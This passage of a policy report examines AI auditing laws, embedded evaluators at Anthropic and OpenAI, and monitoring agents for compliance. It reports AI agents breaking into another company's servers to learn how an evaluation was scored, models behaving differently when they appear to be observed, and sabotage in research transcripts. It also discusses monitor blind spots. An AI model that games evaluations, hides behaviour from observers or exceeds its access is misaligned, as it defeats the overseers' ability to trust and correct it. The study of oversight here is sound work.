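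Developers gain more from a lenient auditor when a certificate brings legal protection. An early version of SB 813 would have had the Attorney General designate private certifiers. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. This would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The legislature dropped the presumption. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it.

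Capture can also happen without anybody shopping for a lenient report, because auditors who spend years with the same client may come to see things its way. Some psychologists have argued that people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, even if they try. The Gujarat results suggest that this is too pessimistic, since auditors there became much more accurate when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about one day at a plant in each of three seasons, and an IVO that monitors a developer all year will get to know its staff far better.

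The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for the enterprise software industry, objected that California's bills created a state auditing regime before the necessary infrastructure existed, and that a separate Californian system would add to fragmentation (BSA, 2026). A year earlier, it had called the auditing ecosystem "immature" and preferred impact assessments, which companies typically carry out themselves (BSA, 2025). But OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

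The worry about fragmentation is reasonable. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend its own licensing system, and California and the federal bill already define "IVO" differently. A Californian IVO is an auditor with recognised expertise in assessing risks, but it need not judge a developer's precautions as a federal IVO would. A firm might need a Californian registration, a Californian designation and a federal licence, each with its own paperwork. However, SB 813 directs its agency to align with existing standards and accept equivalent audits where practicable. According to King, the federal bill would also take precedence over new state rules on auditing.

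The objection about timing is weaker. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said that auditors needed standards and accountability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that such gaps explain why no California bill requiring AI audits had passed. An early version of SB 53 included a yearly audit requirement. If the state waits for qualified auditors before requiring audits, and for an established profession before setting qualifications, it may wait a long time for either. SB 813 doesn't force any developer to hire an IVO, so starting too early would do little harm.

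### How many people can do the work

Probably only a small number of auditors are needed. If ten companies each needed a yearly compliance audit that took eight people four months, the work would total 320 person-months a year, or about 27 people working full-time. If the federal bill passed and four very large developers each needed a permanent IVO team of 15, the total would rise to about 87.

Finding even those 87 could be difficult, because few people understand frontier models, know how to test a company's controls, and have no recent ties to the client. Developers want many of the same people and can usually pay them more. In 2025 the specialist evaluation firms had no experience of compliance reviews, while accountants have that experience but lack expertise in evaluating models.

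In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports an even more demanding view from Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. Eight people would be far too few to meet that standard, which seems excessive for a compliance audit but more reasonable for an adequacy assessment.

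Partnerships could help. The federal bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of the work to specialists, as long as it remains responsible for the whole assessment, and a compliance auditor can contract with experts in model safety instead of employing them. So an accounting firm could check the records while a small laboratory examines the tests.

The bill would not require very large developers to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary has licensed the first one with room for a client, so the assessments would never start if no applicant met the standard. If only one did, it would have every very large developer as a client. The Government Accountability Office, which does research for Congress, would have to report each year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

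A lack of methods is a bigger problem than a lack of staff, at least for adequacy assessments. The Transparency Coalition describes the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary 2023 framework as the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk. King wants Congress to greatly increase funding for the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which develops tests that both officials and private verifiers could use. The draft that preceded the federal bill would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, but the current bill gives the centre no role in licensing.

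Models can also make old tests less reliable. In August 2026, researchers at the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but auditors need to know how a model treats other users. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. Chiodo suggests studying models when they show no sign of detecting observation. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling ordinary conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they occur, and that the field doesn't really know how to solve this problem.

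Under the federal bill, an applicant must explain how its methods will keep pace with new models, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of any IVO whose methods have become obsolete. That rule makes sense when one firm falls behind its competitors. But if no known test worked on a new kind of model, under a strict reading every IVO would lose its licence just when developers most needed outside scrutiny.

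## Evaluators who work inside the company

A yearly audit mostly covers past conduct. In the Illinois example, engineers began using the new model in June 2028, and the auditor signed the report the following March. By then the state could penalize the company for using the untested model for three weeks, but it was too late to cut that use short. An outside evaluator working on site could have asked on the first day why the model was already available.

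An auditor who visits once a year may also never learn that a model existed. A company can train a model, use it heavily for five months and replace it before the next visit. The model's files would still exist, but the auditor wouldn't know to request them.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues against testing only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using a model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. Apollo has since taken on embedded work itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but under the state definitions of an incident, a model doesn't have to be on sale to cause one.

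Periodic reviews can go deeper than tests of a finished model. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how they monitored their own use of AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated, but the report covers only a few weeks at each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

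An *embedded evaluator* has continuing access to a developer's staff and systems, similar to an employee's. It can follow a problem as it develops and choose its questions after learning how the company works. A developer that hosts embedded evaluators still needs a compliance audit, because an auditor has to cover every duty within the audit's scope and reach a finding, while an embedded evaluator could spend three months on one interesting question and never open a release checklist.

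### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so alone if necessary. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents, which is close to compliance work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes the pledge and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check.

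Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. Its six members use company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says that publishing some safety-relevant material would help malicious people or competitors, so it lets evaluators read the material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

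METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first large product of METR's close access. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks from 12 August and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not surprise it.

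A smaller finding matters more for compliance. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

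The public sentence may well have been accurate, but only someone with both versions could see how close it came to being misleading. An Illinois auditor who has to decide whether a developer's statements were misleading will need to make such comparisons.

METR discloses at the start of its report that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could still share its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

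Anthropic said it made the redactions because the hidden details could help its rivals move faster. This could be a sincere safety concern, since Anthropic thinks the field is moving too fast. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would redact the same passages, so readers of the public report can't tell which motive Anthropic had.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope. The protocols also cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

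Two of the assessors have described their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an evaluation of whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
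|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Scope | Broad, with employee-like access | Subversion by models during training, evaluation and internal use | Scope and quality of internal alignment evaluations |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Same as Apollo |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no company veto | Yes, including the conditions and limits of the work | Yes |

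OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise but praised the choice of assessors. He thought it plausibly met OpenAI's weaker commitment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which only requires companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

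An evaluator's scope affects whether they would notice the late biological tests. A METR employee at Anthropic might hear in a meeting that engineers were already using a model and ask to see the test results. At OpenAI, neither Apollo's question nor Transluce's would lead anyone to compare the dates of the biological tests with access logs, and six weeks could easily pass without a new model to test.

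A narrow question can still be useful, because six people working on one difficult problem for four months may produce a method that other evaluators can reuse. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of the Anthropic arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### Six days of close access

METR had already worked inside OpenAI in August, after the July break-in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

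Hugging Face could see from its records what the agents had done on its servers, but only OpenAI had the agents' messages to one another and their written reasoning. Using these, the investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the same message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers. OpenAI could have published all this itself, but an outside account of the agents' motive is more credible because a company has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

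The three investigators had only six days to review the material. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). To read them all in eight-hour days, each investigator would have had to read eight messages a minute and do nothing else. They must have relied heavily on samples, searches or software.

According to Redwood Research's edition of the report, they studied the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they did not cover the warning signs in May. They examined how the agents behaved. A compliance auditor would instead have asked whether OpenAI had kept to its own framework.

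Six days was also too little time to trace the causes of the misbehaviour. The Decoder lists what METR thinks a full investigation should establish, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its causes. METR estimates that such an investigation could take weeks or months and would need deep access.

An evaluator who had been there since spring could have started on those questions much sooner. But that evaluator might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own staff had better access than any visitor and still missed or failed to act on several of the signs.

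### What a bank examiner can do

Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, and Amodei cited the same precedent in his pledge. American regulators keep standing teams at the largest banks, often with offices in the building. The teams read internal reports, attend meetings and monitor the bank's risks all year. The comparison is fair as a description of daily work.

Bank examiners are in a very different legal position from evaluators who work inside an AI company. Federal law lets an examiner of a national bank look into all the bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The bank can't use trade secrecy as a reason to withhold a document, and showing the examiner a privileged document doesn't waive the bank's privilege against other parties.

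Examiners of national banks report to the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official. Other banks answer to the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, depending on their charter. These agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, or remove its officers. They also keep examination findings secret. An examiner who reveals the names of borrowers without permission can go to prison, and even the bank generally can't publish its own examination report.

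| | Resident bank examiners | Embedded AI evaluators in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Federal law | An agreement with the company |
| If the company refuses information | Questions under oath, subpoenas, possible prosecution | The evaluator can publicise the limits on its work |
| Who receives the full findings | The examiner's agency | The company and the evaluator's own organisation |
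| Consequences | Orders, fines, removal of officers | Publicity |
| What the public learns | Formal enforcement orders, but not examination findings | A report with redactions |

Bank examiners tell the government nearly everything and the public very little. Unlike them, METR can publish its conclusions, but the companies have announced no arrangement for it to show the redacted evidence to an official. As a result, nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check whether the evidence supports those conclusions or whether Anthropic redacted more than it needed to. Letting one official read the full report would make this oversight much more like bank supervision than adding more evaluators would.

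Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't revoke. The last objection is the strongest, because METR's only leverage is that people would notice if Anthropic sent it away, or if METR left and explained why. That gives METR some influence today, since Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety. An evaluator would have less influence over a company that had stopped caring about such a reputation, which is the kind of company where oversight matters most.

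### Evaluators assigned by the state

A California bill would legally require some of the cooperation that companies now give voluntarily. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. According to her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), every large frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators assigned by the state. "Large" would mean spending over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so the definition would newly include laboratories that raise billions but sell nothing.

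The bill would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, the same as in the EU, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that State Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor and that the state could order a developer to suspend a model's training or release.

If the state assigned evaluators, a developer could no longer pick them or end their access when their questions became inconvenient. Taking away the choice of evaluator was also one of the reforms in the Gujarat experiment. Assignment alone doesn't settle who pays the evaluators or who reads their reports. Much of the benefit would be lost if the developer paid them directly and could edit their reports before officials saw them.

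### When evaluators grow too close to their hosts

An embedded evaluator is more at risk of capture than a visiting auditor, because the evaluator sees the company's staff every day and relies on them for explanations. For example, an evaluator who hears that the biological tests are running late may know that the testing team is overworked and give them another week.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its failures. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred too much to the banks they supervised, and one person he interviewed had seen this start within three weeks on the job. These examiners had legal powers and public salaries, so neither is enough to prevent evaluators from deferring to the company they work in.

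In AI, evaluators often have ties to a company's staff before they start work there. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR is stricter about money than most auditors. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

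Rotation is the usual remedy, and American regulators typically move the lead examiner of a large bank after about five years. Frontier AI regulation is less than five years old, so AI evaluators would have to move sooner. An evaluator who stayed 18 months and needed three months to learn the company's systems would spend a sixth of the posting learning them. Evaluators who rotated between competing developers would also carry secrets from one to the next.

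Having the residents report to a colleague outside the company costs less. The residents would gather the evidence, and the colleague, who had never met the company's staff, would decide whether a delay was serious. This works only if the colleague can see the evidence, so the confidentiality terms have to cover people outside the company.

Several evaluators can also check one another if their work overlaps. OpenAI has four, but Apollo and Transluce are answering different questions, so if one became too lenient, the other might never notice. The public would learn more if two teams separately judged the same safeguard, especially when they disagreed.

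The yearly auditor could be the best check on the resident evaluators. An auditor who doesn't know them can read their notes and ask when they first knew the tests were late and why they didn't report it.

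## Software agents that monitor compliance

The three investigators who worked inside OpenAI in August had six days and more than 70,000 agent messages to read. A software agent could have read them all, and an overseer could have left it running all year. People who propose using AI for compliance often have one of three different things in mind:

- A developer can use AI to do its own compliance work, such as running the tests its framework promises and drafting its transparency reports. This is *automated compliance*.
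- An overseer can run a *monitoring agent*, an AI system that examines a developer's records for breaches of a rule and reports what it finds.
- A developer can design its working agents, the ones that write code or run experiments, to refuse to break the law themselves. This is *law-following AI*.

Automated compliance might have got the biological tests done on time, and a law-following agent might have refused to give engineers early access to the model. But both belong to the developer, and only the monitoring agent would have reported the late tests or the early access to anyone outside the company.

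As of early December 2026, no regulator is publicly known to run a monitoring agent on an AI developer's internal records. American states receive filings rather than logs, the first Illinois audits are more than a year away, and the EU's AI Office has so far sent written questions. The evidence on such agents therefore comes from experiments, proposals and related fields such as financial auditing.

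### Cheap compliance and the timing of regulation

Legislators risk regulating AI either too early or too late. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that progress in AI eases this dilemma. As models improve, they can do more of the work of complying with a rule, which makes the rule cheaper to obey. A legislature could then get the same safety for less money, or more safety for the same money. O'Keefe and Frazier agree on this point even though they generally disagree about how much to regulate AI.

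O'Keefe and Frazier's argument assumes that AI agents can do much of the work of compliance. Many tasks in AI laws are done on a computer, including testing models, watching for incidents and filing reports. But an agent can't physically guard a data centre, and some tests need human volunteers. Agents also can't shorten a waiting period, so if a law made developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights, the delay would cost as much as ever. The law professor Paul Ohm expects the cost of complying with most rules to fall almost to zero, while O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of it to remain.

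The argument also depends on compliance costs being a large part of the harm regulation does. They sometimes are. California estimated the initial cost of complying with its 2018 privacy law at about $55 billion. But rules can also keep products off the market or help foreign competitors, and O'Keefe and Frazier accept that these harms are just as real. Compliance costs are also a weak objection to the state laws on frontier developers, because those laws place their heavier duties only on large companies. Cheaper compliance would matter more under a law that applied to small firms.

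Timing is the hardest part, because companies pay the full price if a rule takes effect before the software that makes it cheap. O'Keefe and Frazier's solution is an *automatability trigger*, a clause that keeps a law dormant until software can do most of the compliance work. Their example is a law against exporting certain model weights without authorisation. It would cover models that cost over $10 million in computing to train and make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Checking for that ability currently takes a lot of work by human experts. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test exists that

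- wrongly flags no more than 1% of the models outside the law and misses no more than 1% of those it covers;
- costs no more than $10,000 per model and is available on fair terms to every company under the law; and
- produces a summary that people can easily interpret.

A revenue threshold limits compliance costs to companies that can afford them, while a trigger caps the cost for everyone. With a trigger, software firms also know that there will be a market for such a test.

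The main objection, which O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, is that the danger may arise before an adequate test exists. The law would then not be in effect when people most needed it. The AI companies best able to build the test might also be the ones the law would restrict, so they would have a reason not to build it. A reluctant Secretary could also keep rejecting the available tests as inadequate. A legislature could set a date on which the law takes effect even without an adequate test, but companies might then have to pay the costs that the trigger was meant to spare them.

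O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding companies that use approved compliance software, for example with fewer inspections or a presumption that they complied. A company would lose the reward if it gave the software incomplete or misleading information. But fewer inspections would make this harder to detect, because someone would have to inspect the company's records to discover it.

In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that people will not be able to keep large, constantly changing AI systems compliant by hand. They propose two programs that run throughout a system's life. An "Inspector" checks the system against the law. If it finds a defect, a "Mechanic" repairs it by changing the code, data, model or documents. The two programs repeat this process until the Inspector finds no defects.

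This could work well for a dataset with too many errors. It is riskier for a framework that the developer wrote, because a Mechanic that can edit documents could clear a defect by changing what the developer promised. An overseer would need to see every change the Mechanic made as well as the Inspector's final result.

### From a log entry to a finding

In the Illinois example, 400 engineers got access to a new model on 3 June 2028, three weeks before its biological tests finished on 24 June. An outside auditor who wanted a monitoring agent to detect this gap would first need records that the developer couldn't secretly change.

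Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade records by who could have altered them. The weakest evidence is an AI system's own account of what it did. Ordinary logs are better, but whoever runs the servers can rewrite them. A stronger record is digitally signed, and an outside witness holds a fingerprint of the log so that later changes can be detected. The strongest records come from secure hardware that also makes it hard to fake an entry. An auditor checking access dates would want at least the outside witness, because a developer that discovers its own breach has a reason to change the dates.

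Next, someone has to turn the promise into a rule that software can check. The developer promised to test every "new" model before engineers use it "widely". The rule has to specify whether a slightly retrained version is new, and whether the tests finish when the last run ends or when a scientist signs the results. If "widely" means more than 500 people, 400 engineers could use an untested model without breaching the promise. The auditor should therefore settle, or at least approve, these definitions before the agent starts.

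Detection is then easy because the agent only has to compare two dates. It should save the log entries, the exact rule it applied and a list of the records it searched, so a person can repeat the comparison.

A human reviewer then asks the company for an explanation. An administrator may have opened the accounts by mistake without anyone using them, or a nearly identical version may have passed the same tests in May. If the explanation is inadequate, the auditor still has to decide whether three weeks was a material deviation. Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI systems gather evidence but never issue the audit opinion, which would have to be signed by a named person with the authority to withhold it.

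How much of this work software can do depends on the rule. A program can check whether an incident report met the 72-hour deadline by subtracting one time from another, but a person has to choose the starting time, because in New York and Illinois the clock starts with a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. For example, if the developer's own software flags an incident at 10 p.m. on a Friday, an employee might not open the alert until 9 a.m. on Monday. The report is due at 10 p.m. on Monday if the flag itself counts as the company's reasonable belief, or at 9 a.m. on Thursday if that belief begins only when the employee opens the alert.

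Other rules depend almost entirely on judgement. Illinois auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. An agent could list what the developer withheld and identify similar files that other developers handed over. But whether the auditor needs a particular archive of staff messages depends on what else the auditor has seen and what the messages might prove, and a court may have to decide.

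### Rules about the order of events

Many promises in a framework are about order, such as testing before release or approval before access. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, show how to turn such rules into formal monitors. They write each rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The promise about biological tests becomes

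(not wide_use) until tests_done

The monitor has two parts. The labeller, a language model or other program, reads each new record and marks which simple facts are true, such as whether wide use has begun or the tests have finished. A small logic program then works out what must still happen for the company to keep the rule. On 2 June neither fact is true, so the verdict is "not violated or satisfied yet" and the rule carries over unchanged to the next day. On 3 June wide use begins while the tests are unfinished, so the rule becomes false, and the monitor reports a violation along with the entries that caused it. If the tests had finished first, the rule would have become true.

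If the labels are correct, every violation the monitor flags is real, and later events cannot undo it. But a monitor can never detect a breach of a rule that requires a developer to report an incident "eventually", because the developer could still report it later. If the rule sets a deadline, the monitor can check whether the developer met it.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the method in three simulations in which AI agents delivered packages by truck, cooked a meal or did a science experiment. The agents had to follow rules, such as delivering one package before another or measuring a substance's temperature before putting it in a box, and sometimes broke them. The researchers compared formal monitors with language models that read the same logs and looked for violations directly.

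The formal monitors did better in all three settings, and even those using a small language model as a labeller beat the largest models judging alone. Giving the judges correct labels for every step didn't reliably help, so they were having trouble with the order of events as well as with recognising them. All six models tested as labellers were about 98–99% accurate in the science setting, but only 77–79% accurate in the truck setting.

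The comparison somewhat favours the formal method, because the researchers defined the right answers by running the same monitor with perfect labels. In a separate experiment that avoids this problem, they generated random sequences of events and asked language models whether one event ever followed another. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart, and did little better than guessing as the gap grew. Frontier models handled this simple rule even with a gap of 1,000 steps, but became less accurate when the rule had many branches or when they had to check many complex rules at once.

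The study's models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are old by the standards of late 2026, and they worked without tools. A current agent could write a short program to check the order of events, and that program would itself be a formal monitor. It has a practical advantage for an overseer over a model's opinion, because anyone can rerun it and get the same answer.

### Agents that obey the rules themselves

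A monitor can also act before a violation happens. In another experiment, Alamdari and colleagues simulated an agent's next three steps several times to estimate the risk that it would break a rule. If the risk was too high, the system generated five alternative actions and took the one with the fewest predicted violations, reminded the agent of the rule, or handed the step to a copy of the model whose only instruction was to follow the rules.

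The researchers plotted the violation rates with and without these interventions but did not list the percentages. For every combination of model and setting, at least one intervention lowered the rate, and the agents did about as well at their tasks as before. No single intervention worked best in every case, so a developer would have to test them on its own agents.

This kind of steering comes from outside the agent. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe and other colleagues, proposes building the restraint into the agent itself. In the July break-in, for example, agents entered another company's servers while trying to learn how OpenAI scored their evaluation. A person who did that without permission would probably have committed a crime, so a law-following agent should have stopped there, even if that meant a worse score.

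In the case of the late biological tests, an agent that manages user accounts should refuse to open 400 of them before the tests finish, because breaking the framework would also break Illinois law. But the agent would need the framework's terms and the status of the tests, and a manager could falsely tell it that the tests are done.

A company could break the law even if all its software agents obeyed it, for example by failing to file a required incident report. Still, the agents' refusals could help an overseer. A log showing that an agent declined to open the accounts on 3 June, and that a manager opened them by hand an hour later, would be better evidence than the two dates alone.

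### Agents that test models

Some agents audit a model or its work instead of a company. They might question another model for hours to find out whether it deceives users, or read a record of its work to look for sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), both AI models and human auditors with AI assistance had trouble finding sabotage. The nine models tested produced 396 audit reports on 22 research transcripts.

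Better agents of this kind would make model evaluations cheaper and more thorough, but would not show whether a company obeyed the law. For example, questioning the released model, even for a year, would not reveal when its biological tests finished.

The results can still matter for compliance when a promise is about the model itself. If a developer says that its released product refuses requests for help with pathogens, an agent can send thousands of such requests and count the refusals. A low count could show that the statement was false. Illinois allows a defence if the developer made the statement reasonably and in good faith, but to decide that, someone would have to read records of what the staff knew at the time.

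### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a monitoring agent reads 1,000,000 records, 100 of which show a breach. It detects 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other records. The auditor then gets

- 100 × 90% = 90 real alerts; and
- 999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Only 90 of about 1,090 alerts (roughly 8%) are real. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each alert, checking them all takes about 363 hours, or nine working weeks. By the second week the reviewer will probably expect every alert to be false, and may dismiss a real one.

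Raising the agent's detection rate to 99% would hardly help, because only 9% of its alerts would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help far more, leaving about 100 false alerts and making 47% of all alerts real. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish an agent's false-alarm rate alongside its detection rate wherever both have been measured, since an agent that flags everything detects every breach.

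Grouping alerts also saves time. If 400 engineers had early access for three weeks, they could generate thousands of log entries, but a reviewer would only need to investigate once.

False alarms are less of a problem when there are few things to check. Suppose O'Keefe and Frazier's export law covered 5 out of 500 models, and the automated test misclassified 1% of the covered models and 1% of the rest. It would flag about five models that the law covered and about five that it didn't. Only half the alerts would be right, but experts could easily examine ten models by hand.

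Exact rules cause fewer false alarms than vague ones. A program that compares two reliable dates will rarely be wrong, but a language model that reads staff messages for signs of a rushed test will be wrong much more often. Even a labeller that is 98% accurate would mislabel 20,000 of a million records. Auditors should therefore use dates and other structured data where they exist, and use language models only for messages and documents.

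### Missing records and shared blind spots

A monitoring agent can't find a breach in a log it never receives. Marino and Lane warn that incomplete information leads to false findings of compliance. These errors are especially dangerous because they reassure overseers.

Protecting records against tampering doesn't ensure they are complete. A log can be signed and unaltered but stop halfway through the month. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether it is complete, what it was meant to cover, and what was left out and why. Auditors can also look for gaps. Brundage and colleagues suggest sampling logs at random as one way to find important AI systems that a company hasn't shown its auditors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a check on the total amount of computing. If power meters show that a data centre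 did far more computing than its owner declared, some of the work is missing from the records.

Who builds the monitor also matters. The developer knows its own systems best and may already have software that watches them. But if an overseer relied on that software, the developer would decide what the monitor looks for and how serious something must be to trigger an alert, and could change both after an awkward finding. An overseer can still use the developer's alerts as leads, as long as it controls the rules and settings of the monitor on which its own findings depend.

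An independent overseer may still end up using the developer's own model, because it will want a very capable one and most companies that sell such models are themselves under scrutiny. A model that audits records it wrote may overlook the same mistakes it overlooked when writing them. Renting a competitor's model reduces that risk, but the competitor's servers would then process the developer's secrets.

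Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies three sets of 1,000 questions about what follows from a short text. The correct answer to each question was the majority view of 100 people. When judges' errors are correlated, the number of independent votes they provide is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

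where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For nine models with a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed on one of the sets, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have been wrong together. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

Kohli's result comes from language puzzles, so the correlation could be higher or lower in compliance work. But correlated errors could let many more breaches through. If a developer's software and an overseer's agent each miss 10% of breaches and their errors are unrelated, 1% of breaches get past both. At roughly the correlation Kohli found, about 5% would.

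Ghanem and Al-Bander built a mathematical model of such audits. In its worst case, an outside firm that used an AI model from the same family as the developer's caught and reported 9% of the faults that the developer had missed. An internal team with a different kind of AI model and well-protected records caught and reported 52%. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, which measured real audits, the mathematical model relies on key values that the researchers chose themselves, so its results don't show that using a different AI model matters more than having an independent auditor.

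Someone also has to audit the agent, ideally by planting records of invented breaches without telling the people who run it. If the agent finds 45 out of 50, its detection rate is probably near 90%, at least for breaches like those. The overseer should repeat the test whenever someone updates the model or the rules. Checking a random sample of the records the agent passed would be almost useless. In the false-alarm example, the agent misses ten breaches among nearly 999,000 unflagged records, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would have only about a 1% chance of finding even one.

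Firms can easily neglect to monitor how automated tools affect their work. The Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, reviewed the six largest financial audit firms and found that none formally monitored how these tools affected audit quality, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander. Five of the six had no indicators for it.

### Auditors that forget

Developers restrict what human auditors see partly because auditors can't unlearn a trade secret. An AI auditor could read everything, choose each new test based on what it had just found, as a human inspector would, and report only a verdict. Its operators could then erase its memory. Baker and colleagues discussed this in July 2025 as a way for rival governments to check an agreement on AI without revealing their models to each other, but thought it unclear when agents would be capable and reliable enough. Agents have become much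 more capable since, so reliability and security are probably the bigger obstacles now.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) presents a prototype auditor, a language-model agent designed to run on secure hardware. The owner of secret files gives the agent read-only access, and an outside party asks it questions about them. Both sides can inspect its code beforehand. A filter lets only four answers through: true, false, unsure or error. The agent keeps no memory between sessions. Both sides sign a running fingerprint of what it read, so the owner can't later deny having shown it a particular file.

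The system also limits how much an outsider can learn. Each answer is one of four options and carries at most two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits, about as much as ten characters of ordinary text. That is far too little to copy a model's weights. But even one bit can be valuable if it reveals whether a rival uses a particular training method, so the model's owner would also need some say over the questions.

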